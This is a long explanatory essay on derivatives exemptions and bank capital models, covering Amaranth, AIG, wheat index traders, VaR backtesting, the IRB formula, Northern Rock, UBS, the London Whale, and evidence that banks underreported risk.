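The exemption directly undermined a regulated exchange's attempt to limit the positions of Amaranth, a Connecticut hedge fund. In 2001, the New York Mercantile Exchange (Nymex) had replaced most of its energy limits with "accountability levels", which the CFTC allowed for heavily traded contracts. A trader could exceed the level, 12,000 contracts for natural gas, without breaking a rule, but the exchange would then review the position and could order the trader to stop adding to it or to reduce it.

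In 2006 Amaranth bet heavily on the price of gas for the coming winter, and at times it held about 40% of the Nymex contracts for those months. In August Nymex told it to reduce its holdings in the contracts closest to expiry. Amaranth did so and took similar positions on the IntercontinentalExchange (ICE), an electronic market that was exempt under section 2(h). The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in 2007 that the order had moved the fund's trading without reducing it. In September prices moved against Amaranth, and it lost roughly $6 billion.

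The exemption let Amaranth escape when Nymex finally acted. It did not create the fund's position, much of which Amaranth had built on Nymex, where the exchange could see it. The subcommittee also believed that Amaranth's trading had raised the price utilities and other buyers paid for winter gas. This is less certain, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the fund. Amaranth's own investors bore the trading losses.

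In September 2007, Nymex halved its natural gas level for any single month to 6,000 contracts. The next month, the CFTC concluded that Nymex and ICE functioned as one gas market with the same major traders, and that it could not monitor either exchange properly without seeing trading on the other.

### AIG

AIG, the insurance group, sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller compensates the buyer if a debt goes unpaid. At the end of 2007, its swaps covered more than $500 billion of assets. About $78 billion of that covered pools of mortgages and other debts, many of which included subprime loans. The subsidiary that sold the swaps, AIG Financial Products, relied on a model that the economist Gary Gorton had helped to build to estimate how likely the underlying debts were to default. The model indicated that losses were very unlikely, and AIG told investors so.

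But many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash if the market value of the debts fell or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. The model did not estimate these cash demands, which came in 2007 and 2008, long before most of the debts could have defaulted. AIG could not meet them, and on 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion.

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, concluded that AIG failed mainly because it had sold the swaps without initial collateral, capital reserves or hedges. The majority also considered the 2000 Act a turning point on the way to the crisis. The Act did leave AIG free to act on its own estimate. A clearing house would have demanded collateral from the start, and state insurance regulators would have required reserves if they had treated the swaps as insurance.

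Still, strictly enforcing the older rule would have banned these swaps rather than regulated them, because they were too individual to trade on an exchange. The CFTC had also been exempting swaps since 1993. A federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was responsible for supervising the whole AIG group, but its former director later told the commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on the swaps. AIG is the strongest case for saying that exemption contributed to serious public harm, but poor supervision and a model that left out the main danger also contributed.

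### Did exempt index traders raise wheat prices?

By the mid-2000s, many investors were buying commodities through the sort of index that J. Aron had hedged in 1991. In June 2009 the Senate subcommittee reported that these investors had distorted the wheat market in Chicago. According to FoodNavigator-USA's *Senate probe finds excessive wheat market speculation* (2009), the subcommittee found that index traders' outstanding contracts rose from 30,000 in 2004 to 220,000 by mid-2008.

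Its main evidence was the gap between the futures price and the price of actual wheat. The two should meet when a contract expires, because the holder can then take delivery of grain. CLA's *Senate Report Finds Excessive Speculation in Wheat Markets* cites the report's figures for the gap, which widened from 13 cents a bushel in 2004 to $1.53 in 2008, with about two-thirds of the increase coming in the last year. A farmer who had sold futures as a hedge could no longer count on the two prices moving together. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On Excessive Speculation in the Wheat Market*, the traders had pushed up futures prices "in the aggregate". The subcommittee did not accuse any one trader of manipulation.

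The exemptions accounted for part of the buying. The subcommittee calculated that six exempt index traders could together hold about 130,000 wheat contracts, when the standard limit would have allowed them 39,000. But strictly enforcing the limit might not have kept the other 91,000 contracts out of the market, because investors could have spread their money among more dealers, each with its own limit.

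The agricultural economist Scott Irwin had heard the accusation before, and he titled his reply "Index Funds and Commodity Prices... Here We Go Again" (Irwin 2009, in *Speculation in Commodity Markets*). In a 2010 study for the OECD, he and Dwight Sanders tested whether past prices and changes in index traders' positions together predicted later price changes better than past prices alone. They found almost no evidence of this. In earlier work they had pointed out that prices also soared for products that index funds did not buy, such as edible beans.

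Irwin and other economists offered another explanation for the gap, the contract's fixed storage fee. Someone who took delivery in Chicago received a certificate for stored wheat and paid this fee. When storage elsewhere cost more, the certificate was worth more than the wheat alone, and the futures price rose with it. The exchange let the fee vary from 2010, and the gap narrowed. This is good evidence that the contract's design caused much of the problem. Index traders' buying may still have contributed by raising the price of later contracts, which would have made storing wheat more profitable.

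Irwin and Sanders's test also has a weakness. It looks for price changes in later weeks, so it misses the effect of a large order that moves the price in the week it is placed. In 2012, Ke Tang and Wei Xiong instead compared commodities inside the popular indexes with commodities outside them. From about 2004, prices inside the indexes moved increasingly in step with oil, and more so than prices outside. That suggests that index investors affected how prices moved together, but it does not establish that they caused the high prices of 2008. The evidence so far does not prove that exempt traders drove the price of wheat itself.

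The exemptions had a clearer effect on the CFTC's own data. Its weekly reports had classed exempt swap dealers as "commercial" traders, alongside farmers and millers. By 2006 these dealers and similar traders held a significant share of the contracts to buy in several major markets, so the reports no longer reliably showed what traditional hedgers were doing. In 2007 the CFTC began to publish index traders' positions separately. The following year, its staff concluded that a swap dealer's futures trades combined its clients' hedging and speculation. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Whether To Eliminate the Bona Fide Hedge Exemption* (2009) asked whether dealers should keep their relief only if they reported their large speculative clients or certified that none exceeded a limit.

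### How Congress and the CFTC narrowed the exemptions

Congress dealt first with the electronic markets. The 2008 Farm Bill covered contracts that significantly affected prices elsewhere, for instance because traders used them as a reference. A market that listed such a contract had to monitor trading, guard against manipulation and adopt position limits or accountability levels, and the CFTC would receive daily reports on large traders. These reports would have let officials see Amaranth's holdings on both markets. Jickling notes that the Farm Bill left private swaps alone, although the same firms used them to trade the same commodities. The CFTC believed these swaps had little direct effect on other markets and would be very costly to monitor.

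The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went much further by repealing the section 2(h) exemptions, requiring dealers to register and report their swaps, and sending many standardised swaps through clearing houses. It also narrowed the definition of a hedge in physical commodities, so a dealer could no longer exceed a federal limit simply because it had a financial risk to offset. It could still exceed the limit to hedge a swap if its customer was using the swap to hedge a physical business. J. Aron's trade with the pension fund would not have qualified, because the fund was not hedging such a business.

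The CFTC took another decade to put this into practice. It issued position limits in 2011, but a federal court struck them down in 2012 because the agency had wrongly treated the statute as plainly requiring them. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives*, proposed in 2020, covered 25 physical commodities. The agency adopted a final rule that October, this time based on a finding that the limits were necessary. Traders with risk-management exemptions had to unwind positions above the limits by 2023.

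The 2020 rule was still in force in 2025. For contracts on anything other than farm products, its federal limits apply only in the month when the contract comes due. Before that month, natural gas traders still face the exchange's own limits or accountability levels. Amaranth held most of its winter bet in contracts at that earlier stage. A trader generally has to be an eligible contract participant, which depends on wealth and status, to enter into a swap away from an exchange. A non-financial company hedging its business may also keep its swaps out of a clearing house if it reports how it generally meets its financial obligations.

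## How do banks set capital with their own models, and what happened at approved banks?

Banking regulators examined a bank's risk management itself, whereas the CFTC granted most of its exemptions according to the type of trader applying. From the late 1990s, a bank that wanted to calculate its own capital requirement for trading had to show officials its model, keep its risk staff independent of its traders and count how often its losses exceeded its estimates. About ten years later, banks could get similar permission for loans. Northern Rock, UBS and JPMorgan all had permission to use their own models for trading or loans, and all three ran into serious trouble.

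### Value-at-risk and the multiplier of three

The first Basel Accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital against borrowers who might not repay, but not specifically against falls in market prices. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed fixed charges for price falls, and banks asked to use their own models instead. According to the Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), the fixed charges became the standard rule, but national supervisors could let a bank use its internal model if it met certain conditions. Supervisors had until the end of 1997 to put this into effect.

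A bank with permission to use its own model had to calculate its value-at-risk (VaR) every day, at the 99% level and for a ten-day period, using at least a year of past prices. Its capital requirement was the previous day's VaR or three times its average VaR over the last 60 business days, whichever was higher. Suppose a bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. The rule let it convert this to a ten-day figure by multiplying by the square root of ten, which gives $31.6 million. If that is also its 60-day average, it needs about $95 million of capital. The square-root shortcut works if daily price changes are independent and equally volatile, but it can understate losses when one day's fall leads to further falls over the ten days.

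Some banks told the committee that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier, and others warned that a multiplier as high as three would leave banks little reason to use models. The committee replied that the multiplier was needed to turn a daily estimate of ordinary losses into a cushion against losses that build up over a long bad period, and that many banks scaled up their own estimates for the same reason.

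The multiplier also had to make up for faults in the models that the committee already knew about. Extreme price movements happen more often than the bell curve in many models implies. Volatility and correlations (the tendency of different prices to move together) can change abruptly. Most models measured the positions a bank held at the end of the day and missed its trading during the day. They also simplified the pricing of options and could not adequately capture exceptional events. The choice of three was a judgement about all these problems, and past data could not show that it was high enough.

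Some of the committee's other choices mattered a great deal in 2007. It recognised that a short price history can produce a very low risk estimate if the market has been unusually calm, while a long one makes the estimate slow to respond when conditions change. It required at least one year of history and otherwise left the length largely to banks. It also let banks assume that losses in one market would be partly offset by gains in another, if past correlations supported this and the supervisor considered their method sound.

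The committee was stricter about risks specific to one security, such as the chance that a bond's issuer defaults. Banks had given it little evidence that their models captured these risks, so at first it required them to hold at least half the capital set by the standard rule for that type of risk.

### Why backtesting has three zones

Officials check a VaR model by counting exceptions, which are days when the bank loses more than the model's estimate. The capital requirement uses ten-day estimates, but the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) uses one-day estimates for this check because a trading bank can change its positions so much in ten days that the comparison would mean little. Each quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the past year, about 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three.

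It is hard to decide how many exceptions are too many. As the earlier example showed, an official who objects to models with five or more exceptions will object to some accurate ones and still miss many bad ones. A higher threshold would reduce the first error but increase the second. The committee found no single threshold that kept both errors low, so it divided the results into green, yellow and red zones. The table gives the chance that a model lands in each zone, calculated from the committee's figures.

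| True share of days with an exception | Green: 0 to 4 | Yellow: 5 to 9 | Red: 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The committee set the zone boundaries based on how likely an accurate model is to produce a given number of exceptions. The yellow zone begins at five, the first number for which the chance of that many exceptions or fewer reaches 95%. The red zone begins at ten, where that chance reaches 99.99%.

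A bank in the green zone faces no penalty. In the yellow zone, its supervisor would normally raise the multiplier by 0.40 for five exceptions, and by up to 0.85 for nine. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of outcomes. If profits and losses follow a bell curve, a bank has to raise a 98% estimate by about 14% to reach the 99% level. Raising the multiplier of three by 14% gives about 3.4, which is where the 0.40 comes from. The committee warned that the gap would be wider if extreme losses were more common than the bell curve implies.

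In the yellow zone, the burden is on the bank to prove that its model is sound. The supervisor should raise the multiplier if the exceptions arose because the bank left out some positions or made an arithmetical mistake, but may be more lenient if they followed a burst of volatility that nearly every model would have missed. In the red zone, the multiplier normally rises to four, and the bank has to start improving the model immediately. The committee allowed for leniency even here if markets had undergone a "major regime shift", but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

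All these probabilities assume that exceptions on different days are independent. *Panel Discussion*, a set of statements on the new rules, criticised the framework for treating a year as 250 separate experiments and for leaving the consequences of failure largely to the authorities' discretion. In practice, volatile days tend to follow one another. A bank can go for years with no exceptions and then have 20 in a few months, so its capital requirement rises just when new capital is hardest to raise.

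The count also ignores the size of each loss. A loss just above VaR and a loss of ten times VaR each count as one exception, although the committee told supervisors to worry more about the larger one. The penalty stops rising at ten exceptions, when the multiplier has gone from three to four and increased the requirement by a third.

### Loans and the internal ratings-based approach

Basel II, which the Basel Committee published in 2004, extended the use of banks' own estimates from trading to lending. Its standard rule gives fixed risk weights, such as 100% for a loan to a company without a credit rating. Under the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), a bank puts its own estimates into a formula set by the committee. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) calls these estimates the "primary inputs" to the calculation.

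The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank loses after recoveries if the borrower defaults. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes when it defaults, which for a credit line may be much more than it owes today. Maturity is the time left on the loan, which matters because a longer loan gives a company's finances more time to deteriorate. In the "foundation" version for companies, the bank estimates only the PD and the committee's rules generally supply the rest. In the "advanced" version, the bank estimates the LGD and the exposure as well.

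For a loan to a company, the capital requirement per euro lent is

*K* = LGD × [*N*((*G*(PD) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − PD] × maturity adjustment.

Here *N* is the cumulative normal distribution and *G* is its inverse. *R* is a correlation that measures how much borrowers tend to get into trouble together, and the committee sets it between 12% and 24% for large companies. The expression beginning with *N* estimates the share of similar borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts the ordinary default rate because the bank should already have covered ordinary losses through its interest charges and provisions.

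Take a €100 million loan to a large company, with an LGD of 45%, 2.5 years to run and a stated PD of 1%. The formula puts defaults in the very bad year at about 14.0%. The bank would lose 45% of that, or 6.3% of the amount lent. Subtracting the ordinary loss of 0.45% leaves 5.9%, and the maturity adjustment raises it to 7.39%. The bank therefore needs about €7.4 million of capital. At a minimum ratio of 8%, that equals a risk weight of 92.3%.

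Now the bank changes only the stated PD, to 0.5%. The estimate for the very bad year falls to 9.8%, the risk weight to 69.6% and the capital requirement to about €5.6 million. That is a quarter, or €1.8 million, less capital, although the borrower is as likely to default as before. Both risk weights match the table in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), which assumes the same maturity. The example leaves out the factor of 1.06 by which Basel II later multiplied IRB results. LGD has an even stronger effect than PD, because halving it would halve the requirement.

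A bank can't easily tell from experience whether a PD of 0.5% is right. Suppose it lends to 200 companies and states a PD of 0.5% for each when the true figure is 1%. It expects one default a year and will get two on average. If the defaults are independent, it will still see one or none in about 40% of years. A bank can compare a VaR model's estimates with results 250 times a year, but it gets only one annual count of defaults to compare with its PD estimate for these companies, and several good years in a row may only mean there has been no recession.

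Supervisors therefore had to rely more on reviewing the bank's process. Basel II required at least seven grades for companies that were not in default, and someone who did not stand to gain from the loan had to assign or approve each grade. The bank needed at least five years of data behind its PD estimates and had to add a margin for likely errors. An independent unit had to run the rating system, and internal auditors or a similar function had to review it at least once a year. A bank could apply only after using a broadly similar system for three years.

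The best-known condition, the "use test", required a bank's ratings and loss estimates to play an essential part in how it approved loans, managed risk and allocated capital internally. The bank could not run a rating system merely to satisfy the regulator. The reasoning is that a bank that rates its borrowers too favourably to save capital will also lend to the wrong people and charge them too little. But Basel II let a bank use different estimates for capital and for pricing if it documented and explained the differences. A bank that believed its own optimistic estimates could also pass the test.

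The committee did not want capital to drop all at once, so its framework, published by its host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), included a temporary floor linked to the 1988 rules. The floor started at 95% for banks using the foundation version. Economists have since tested whether banks understate their estimates, and regulators later added a permanent output floor. A bank can also fail because of a risk that its approved model was never meant to measure.

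### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank whose assets grew from £15.8 billion at the end of 1997 to £101 billion at the end of 2006. On 29 June 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks, approved its application to use the IRB approach. In Britain, such approval was a "waiver" of the ordinary rules. Northern Rock's chief executive, Adam Applegarth, said the approval followed two and a half years of work, including several stress tests.

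The blog post *Northern Rock* (2007) quotes the interim results that the bank published on 25 July. The bank's risk-weighted assets had fallen 44%, from about £33.9 billion to £18.9 billion. At the 8% minimum, this cut the capital it needed for those assets from £2.7 billion to £1.5 billion. The average risk weight on its home loans fell from 50% to around 15%.

Only part of that was due to the bank's own model. Basel II had also cut the standard weight on ordinary mortgages to 35% because mortgages had a good record. A £100,000 mortgage required £4,000 of capital under the 1988 rules, £2,800 under the new standard rule and about £1,200 under Northern Rock's estimates.

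Northern Rock raised its interim dividend by 30% and said it might return a further £300 million to £400 million to shareholders over the next few years. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* also reported the bank's repeated warning that higher funding costs would slow profit growth.

Deposits from the public provided only 22% of Northern Rock's funding at the end of 2006, down from 63% in 1997. It raised most of the rest by selling securities backed by its mortgages and by borrowing from other financial firms, often for less than a year. On 9 August 2007 the markets for this funding froze. The bank had planned to sell another £5 billion of mortgage securities in mid-September but could not find buyers. It turned to the Bank of England, and the BBC reported this on the evening of 13 September. Queues formed outside branches the next morning. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's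 *Fifth Report* called this the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The run stopped only after the government guaranteed the deposits.

Northern Rock failed because it ran out of funding, not because losses had used up its measured capital. In the last four months of 2007, it lost £15.3 billion of retail deposits and more than £11 billion of unsecured borrowing and deposits from financial firms. The £1.2 billion difference in its capital requirement would have replaced less than a twentieth of that. The larger dividend took no money out of the bank, because the bank cancelled it in September, a month before it was due. More capital might have reassured some lenders, but other banks with mortgages and ample capital were also struggling to borrow.

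The IRB formula estimates losses on loans. It has no input for the chance that a bank's own lenders will refuse to renew their loans, so even perfect mortgage estimates would not have shown that Northern Rock's funding was at risk. The FSA had a separate liquidity rule, but it was meant to ensure that a bank could survive the first week of a crisis. Northern Rock had run 20 stress scenarios, including 15 that involved liquidity, but none in which all its funding markets closed together for a long time.

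The FSA's handling of the approval is harder to excuse. Its chief executive later said the agency told Northern Rock in July 2007 that it was very unhappy with the bank's stress scenarios, another important part of its risk management. The FSA had let the bank hold less capital weeks earlier. Applegarth, however, remembered the FSA asking mainly about credit losses, such as those from a 40% fall in house prices. The Treasury Committee held the directors chiefly responsible for a "reckless business model", and found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. In *FSA replies to Treasury's allegations of failure*, the agency accepted that there had been "clearly supervisory failings".

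Capital had some relevance too. Property Week, summarising a report in The Times, said the bank had broken capital rules six months before its collapse, although it had reported a capital ratio of 9.74% at the end of March 2007.

The information behind the bank's reputation for safe lending is also doubtful. The bank had told investors that its arrears were about half the industry average. In 2010 the FSA fined two former executives because the bank had left about 1,900 loans out of its arrears figures. Including them would have raised the rate from 0.42% to 0.68% of mortgages. In 2008, after house prices fell, the bank had arrears above the industry average. By then in public ownership, it lost about £1.4 billion that year, though not all of it on bad loans. The 15% weight therefore looks too low in hindsight, but it did not cause the run.

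### UBS

In 2007, UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, lost about $18.7 billion on investments that were linked to American mortgages and that its model was supposed to measure. It explained the losses in a report to shareholders in April 2008. The largest part came from "super senior" slices of pools of mortgage-backed securities. The owner of a super senior slice loses money only after the owners of every other slice have lost theirs, and rating agencies had given most of these slices AAA, their highest grade.

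UBS's model used that rating to choose which past prices to apply. AAA securities of this kind had barely moved in price in the previous five years, so even slices that UBS had not hedged added little to its VaR. For many other slices, its traders had bought protection against only the first few per cent of losses. Past price movements suggested that this was enough, and UBS's risk systems treated the positions as fully hedged. When the underlying mortgages went bad in 2007, losses far exceeded the protected amount.

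UBS reported 29 backtesting exceptions for 2007 and 50 for 2008. Deutsche Bank reported 12 and 35. An accurate model should have produced two or three a year, and ten or more put a bank in the red zone.

The regime shift that the Basel Committee had anticipated explains part of this. Volatility jumped across many markets at once, and almost any model that relied on recent years would have missed some of the losses. The shift is a weaker excuse for 2008, when the crisis was already in the data but UBS had even more exceptions than in 2007. A model that uses five years of prices adjusts slowly because a few terrible months make up only a small part of its history, a drawback the committee had identified in 1996.

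Backtesting showed that the models were inadequate only after UBS had bought the securities. While the market was calm, a model that left out the danger could have stayed in the green zone, as could one that measured it correctly. A higher multiplier would have raised UBS's capital requirement for trading by at most a third, which would not have helped much because the estimate behind that requirement left out most of the risk on the bank's largest losing positions.

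UBS also used the model for positions it did not suit. A ten-day VaR makes sense for positions that a bank can sell or hedge within about ten days, but UBS classed its super senior slices as trading assets even though there was hardly any market for them. UBS's report also criticised its risk controllers for relying on ratings and failing to examine the underlying mortgages. A more careful bank could have noticed the problem without a better formula by asking who would buy the securities and how many of the homeowners could pay.

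The standard rule might not have protected UBS much better. Its fixed charge for specific risk also relied on credit ratings, and for highly rated securities with more than two years to run, it was 1.6% of their value, or $160 million on a $10 billion holding. The case is good evidence against UBS's model, but it does not prove that a fixed charge would have prevented the losses. In October 2008 the Swiss government put 6 billion francs into the bank, and the Swiss National Bank agreed to finance a fund to take over as much as $60 billion of its assets.

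### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, whose value depended on how likely companies were to default. One of its traders in London took such large positions that others in the market called him the London Whale. The portfolio lost about $6.2 billion in 2012. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and the bank both published long reports on the losses in 2013.

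In January 2012, the value-at-risk (VaR) of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days. The bank had set that limit itself, and it was separate from its capital requirement. CIO staff believed the existing model overstated their risk and were already working on a new one. The bank's model reviewers approved the new model at the end of the month. The CIO's VaR then fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the office had not halved its positions, and the bank was no longer over its limit.

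Staff ran the new model through a chain of spreadsheets, copying data from one to another by hand. One spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This halved the result, and the bank's investigators thought it had probably halved the model's measure of volatility as well. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The reviewers had approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process, but it did not.

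In the first three months of 2012, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. In May, JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the CIO's average VaR for the quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The faulty model's lower figures had removed one of several warnings and given the traders more room under the limits. But the traders chose the trades, and the CIO had already broken other limits without cutting its positions.

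Even the old model would not have shown how much the bank stood to lose. The CIO owned so much of some contracts that it could not sell without moving the price against itself, and other traders knew it. VaR models estimate losses from past price changes, which came from a period when the CIO was not trying to exit a position that large.

The bank's supervisor, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received routine reports that mentioned the breach and predicted that the new model would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%. The subcommittee found that officials did not follow up. Someone should have checked the arithmetic, because such a large drop in reported risk came just after a breach and with no matching sale of assets.

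The subcommittee also published emails and a presentation in which CIO staff discussed how to reduce the portfolio's capital requirement by dividing trades between models, which they presented as optimisation. This suggests that they saw the choice of model partly as a way to lower the requirement, even if the arithmetical mistake was innocent. Neither report shows that anyone made that mistake on purpose.

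JPMorgan's capital easily absorbed the loss. The bank earned a record profit of about $21 billion in 2012, and no depositor or taxpayer had to rescue it. A defender of internal models can fairly say that the capital rules worked even though one office's risk controls failed.

The bank also had a better estimate at the time, from the comprehensive risk measure, another model it was preparing to use to set capital for portfolios like this one. In late February 2012, that model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year, very close to what it eventually lost. The CIO's head of market risk wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage".

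## Do banks report risk accurately when their capital depends on it?

Northern Rock, UBS and JPMorgan are well known because something went wrong, so they are poor evidence about the many other banks that regulators allowed to use their own models. Economists have since compared banks' risk estimates with one another and with what happened later. They can fairly easily find estimates that turned out too low, but finding out why is much harder.

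Suppose a bank's traders lose more than $10 million on one day in 100, but the bank reports a limit of $8 million to reduce its required capital. If its daily results follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the reported limit on about eight days a year instead of two or three. The same will happen to a bank that reports its honest estimate if markets become 25% more volatile than its model predicted. To separate deliberate underreporting from honest error, a researcher needs to compare cases where the honest errors should be alike and only the reward for reporting a low number differs.

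### German loans under two sets of rules

Germany created such a comparison when it introduced Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 German banks in the study described below, 45 applied to use the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), in which a bank's own estimate of a borrower's probability of default (PD) helps set its capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve the model behind each loan portfolio, so these banks moved their loans to IRB one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. During that time, the banks reported PDs for all these loans, but only the PDs on loans already moved affected their capital requirements.

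In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig concluded from these loans that banks "systematically underreported risk". The detailed figures below come from their 2021 working paper. They used 2008–2012 data from the German central bank's register of large loans, which covers exposures of at least €1.5 million. The table shows only loans from the 45 banks.

| | PD affected capital | PD did not affect capital |
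|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight under the IRB formula | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| Average initial loss on loans | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

For loans whose estimated probability of default (PD) affected capital, banks' estimates were too low in every year. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014), in an early working paper, put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The shortfall remained after the German economy recovered, so a recession might explain it only in 2008 and 2009. For loans whose PD did not affect capital, the same banks' estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

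The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one that had moved its loan to the new approach and one that had not. Both banks were estimating the same thing, because German loan contracts generally treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. For the same company in the same year, the PD was 22% to 29% lower at the bank whose capital depended on it. If the median PD of 0.38% was too low by the same proportion, the right figure was between 0.49% and 0.54%, and the bank needed capital of 5.85% to 6.09% of the unsecured loan instead of 5.19%.

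Supervisors approved the models with the most data first, so the order of approval was not random, but this probably doesn't explain the result. More data should have made the PDs on those loans more accurate. The approved models were slightly better at separating the companies that later defaulted from those that did not, but a model can rank borrowers correctly and still give nearly all of them a PD that is too low.

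The shortfall was also largest where a low PD saved the most capital. Under the IRB formula, cutting a PD from 0.5% to 0.1% lowers the requirement far more than cutting it from 5.4% to 5.0%. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, banks reported an average PD of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. In the quarter with the highest PDs, the actual default rate was only 1.2 times the reported one. Behn and colleagues roughly estimated that replacing the reported PDs with actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirements by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The quarter of loans with the lowest PDs accounted for €24.4 billion of this.

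Sorting loans by their reported PD exaggerates the contrast, because even honest estimates contain random errors and many of the very lowest will be too low by chance. But random errors would also have made the highest PDs too high, and these were too low as well. Sorting loans by the bank's capital ratio avoids this problem. PDs were well below actual default rates at banks with ratios of up to 9.9%, and above them at banks with ratios over 16.7%. For the same company in the same year, banks also reported lower PDs if they had less capital or earned more of their income from lending. Larger banks, however, reported higher PDs than smaller ones, which fits the pattern less well. Behn and colleagues suggest that large banks may have had other ways to lower their capital requirements.

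### What the banks may have known

Behn and colleagues found that interest rates were higher on the loans with lower estimated probabilities of default, even when they compared loans to the same company in the same period. A bank that sincerely believed a borrower was safe should have charged less, so the researchers infer that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it but left it out of the estimates they gave supervisors.

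The evidence from interest rates is suggestive but not conclusive. The register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayment patterns and companies' accounts, which they could do for only 11,759 of several hundred thousand yearly loan observations. A bank can also charge a safe customer more if the customer cannot borrow elsewhere, as Behn, Haselmann and Vig acknowledged in an earlier draft (2015). The incentive tests, which do not use interest rates, are stronger evidence that the reward for a low PD mattered.

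Behn and colleagues found the problem mainly in new loans. The banks do not seem to have lowered their old estimates, since the estimated probability of default (PD) on an existing relationship did not change significantly once the researchers began to count it under the new approach. Among loans that had moved to the new approach, PDs fell short of actual defaults by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans still under the standard rule showed no such difference. One possible explanation is that staff stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its managers. They could do this without changing the approved formula, and a supervisor would have found it hard to see.

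A more innocent explanation is the "winner's curse". If three banks honestly estimate a company's PD at 0.6%, 1.0% and 1.4%, and the true figure is 1.0%, the most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, so the register shows only the 0.6%. The PDs on new loans are then too low, even though the banks' estimates are right on average. Behn and colleagues could not rule this out, but the interest rates suggest it is not the whole explanation, since a bank that won business through optimism should have charged lower rates.

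They also considered whether the rules had been too rigid, since a bank that overrode its approved model too often would attract supervisors' attention. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. But loans under the advanced version of the approach, in which the bank also estimates how much it would lose after a default, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the simpler version. They compared only averages here because the samples were too small for the stricter tests.

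Supervisors had approved all these models. They had hundreds to check, usually examined them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. A shortfall that is obvious across 238,000 observations can easily look like bad luck in a single portfolio.

### Several banks, one borrower

In the United States, banks often lend to large companies in groups called syndicates. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the risk estimates that members of the same syndicate gave to regulators, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. An earlier version (2014) found differences in the estimated probability of default of as much as one percentage point at the level of a bank's whole portfolio.

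The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's usual tendency to report high or low, so permanently optimistic models at low-capital banks cannot explain it. The link was also stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge. Low-capital banks' estimates explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that they contained less information about the borrowers.

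The comparison can show only that some banks report lower risk than others. If every bank in a syndicate understated risk by the same amount, their estimates would agree and the comparison would not reveal it. It also cannot rule out every honest explanation for a bank's estimates changing as its capital falls, such as the loss of its best analysts.

Other American evidence is more favorable to the banks, at least on PDs. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, examined syndicated loans that at least two of nine large banks had rated. The banks' PDs for the same loans differed a great deal, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median bank, so most of the disagreement went in both directions, as honest disagreement would. A study of PDs alone could miss systematic differences in banks' estimates of the share of a loan they would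 lose after a default. Firestone and Rezende found that many banks differed systematically from the median on these estimates, by enough to affect their capital requirements.

Lenders also have different information about a borrower. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, uses the probabilities of default that syndicate members report to the Federal Reserve. It traces disagreement between the banks' estimates to several sources, including their models, incentives and access to private information. Loans on which the banks disagreed for these reasons carried higher interest rates when they were made.

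In an exercise published in January 2013, the Basel Committee asked large international banks to run their trading models on the same hypothetical portfolios, so that differences in their actual holdings would not affect the comparison. For the most diversified portfolio, the resulting capital requirement ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. Some of that gap arose because supervisors had set different multipliers for different banks.

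In July 2013 the committee published a similar exercise on lending, in which 32 banks rated the same governments, banks and large companies. It calculated how much each bank's capital ratio would move from a starting point of 10% if the typical estimates replaced the bank's own. The ratio would have moved up or down by about two percentage points for the most extreme banks, but by less than one point for 22 of the 32.

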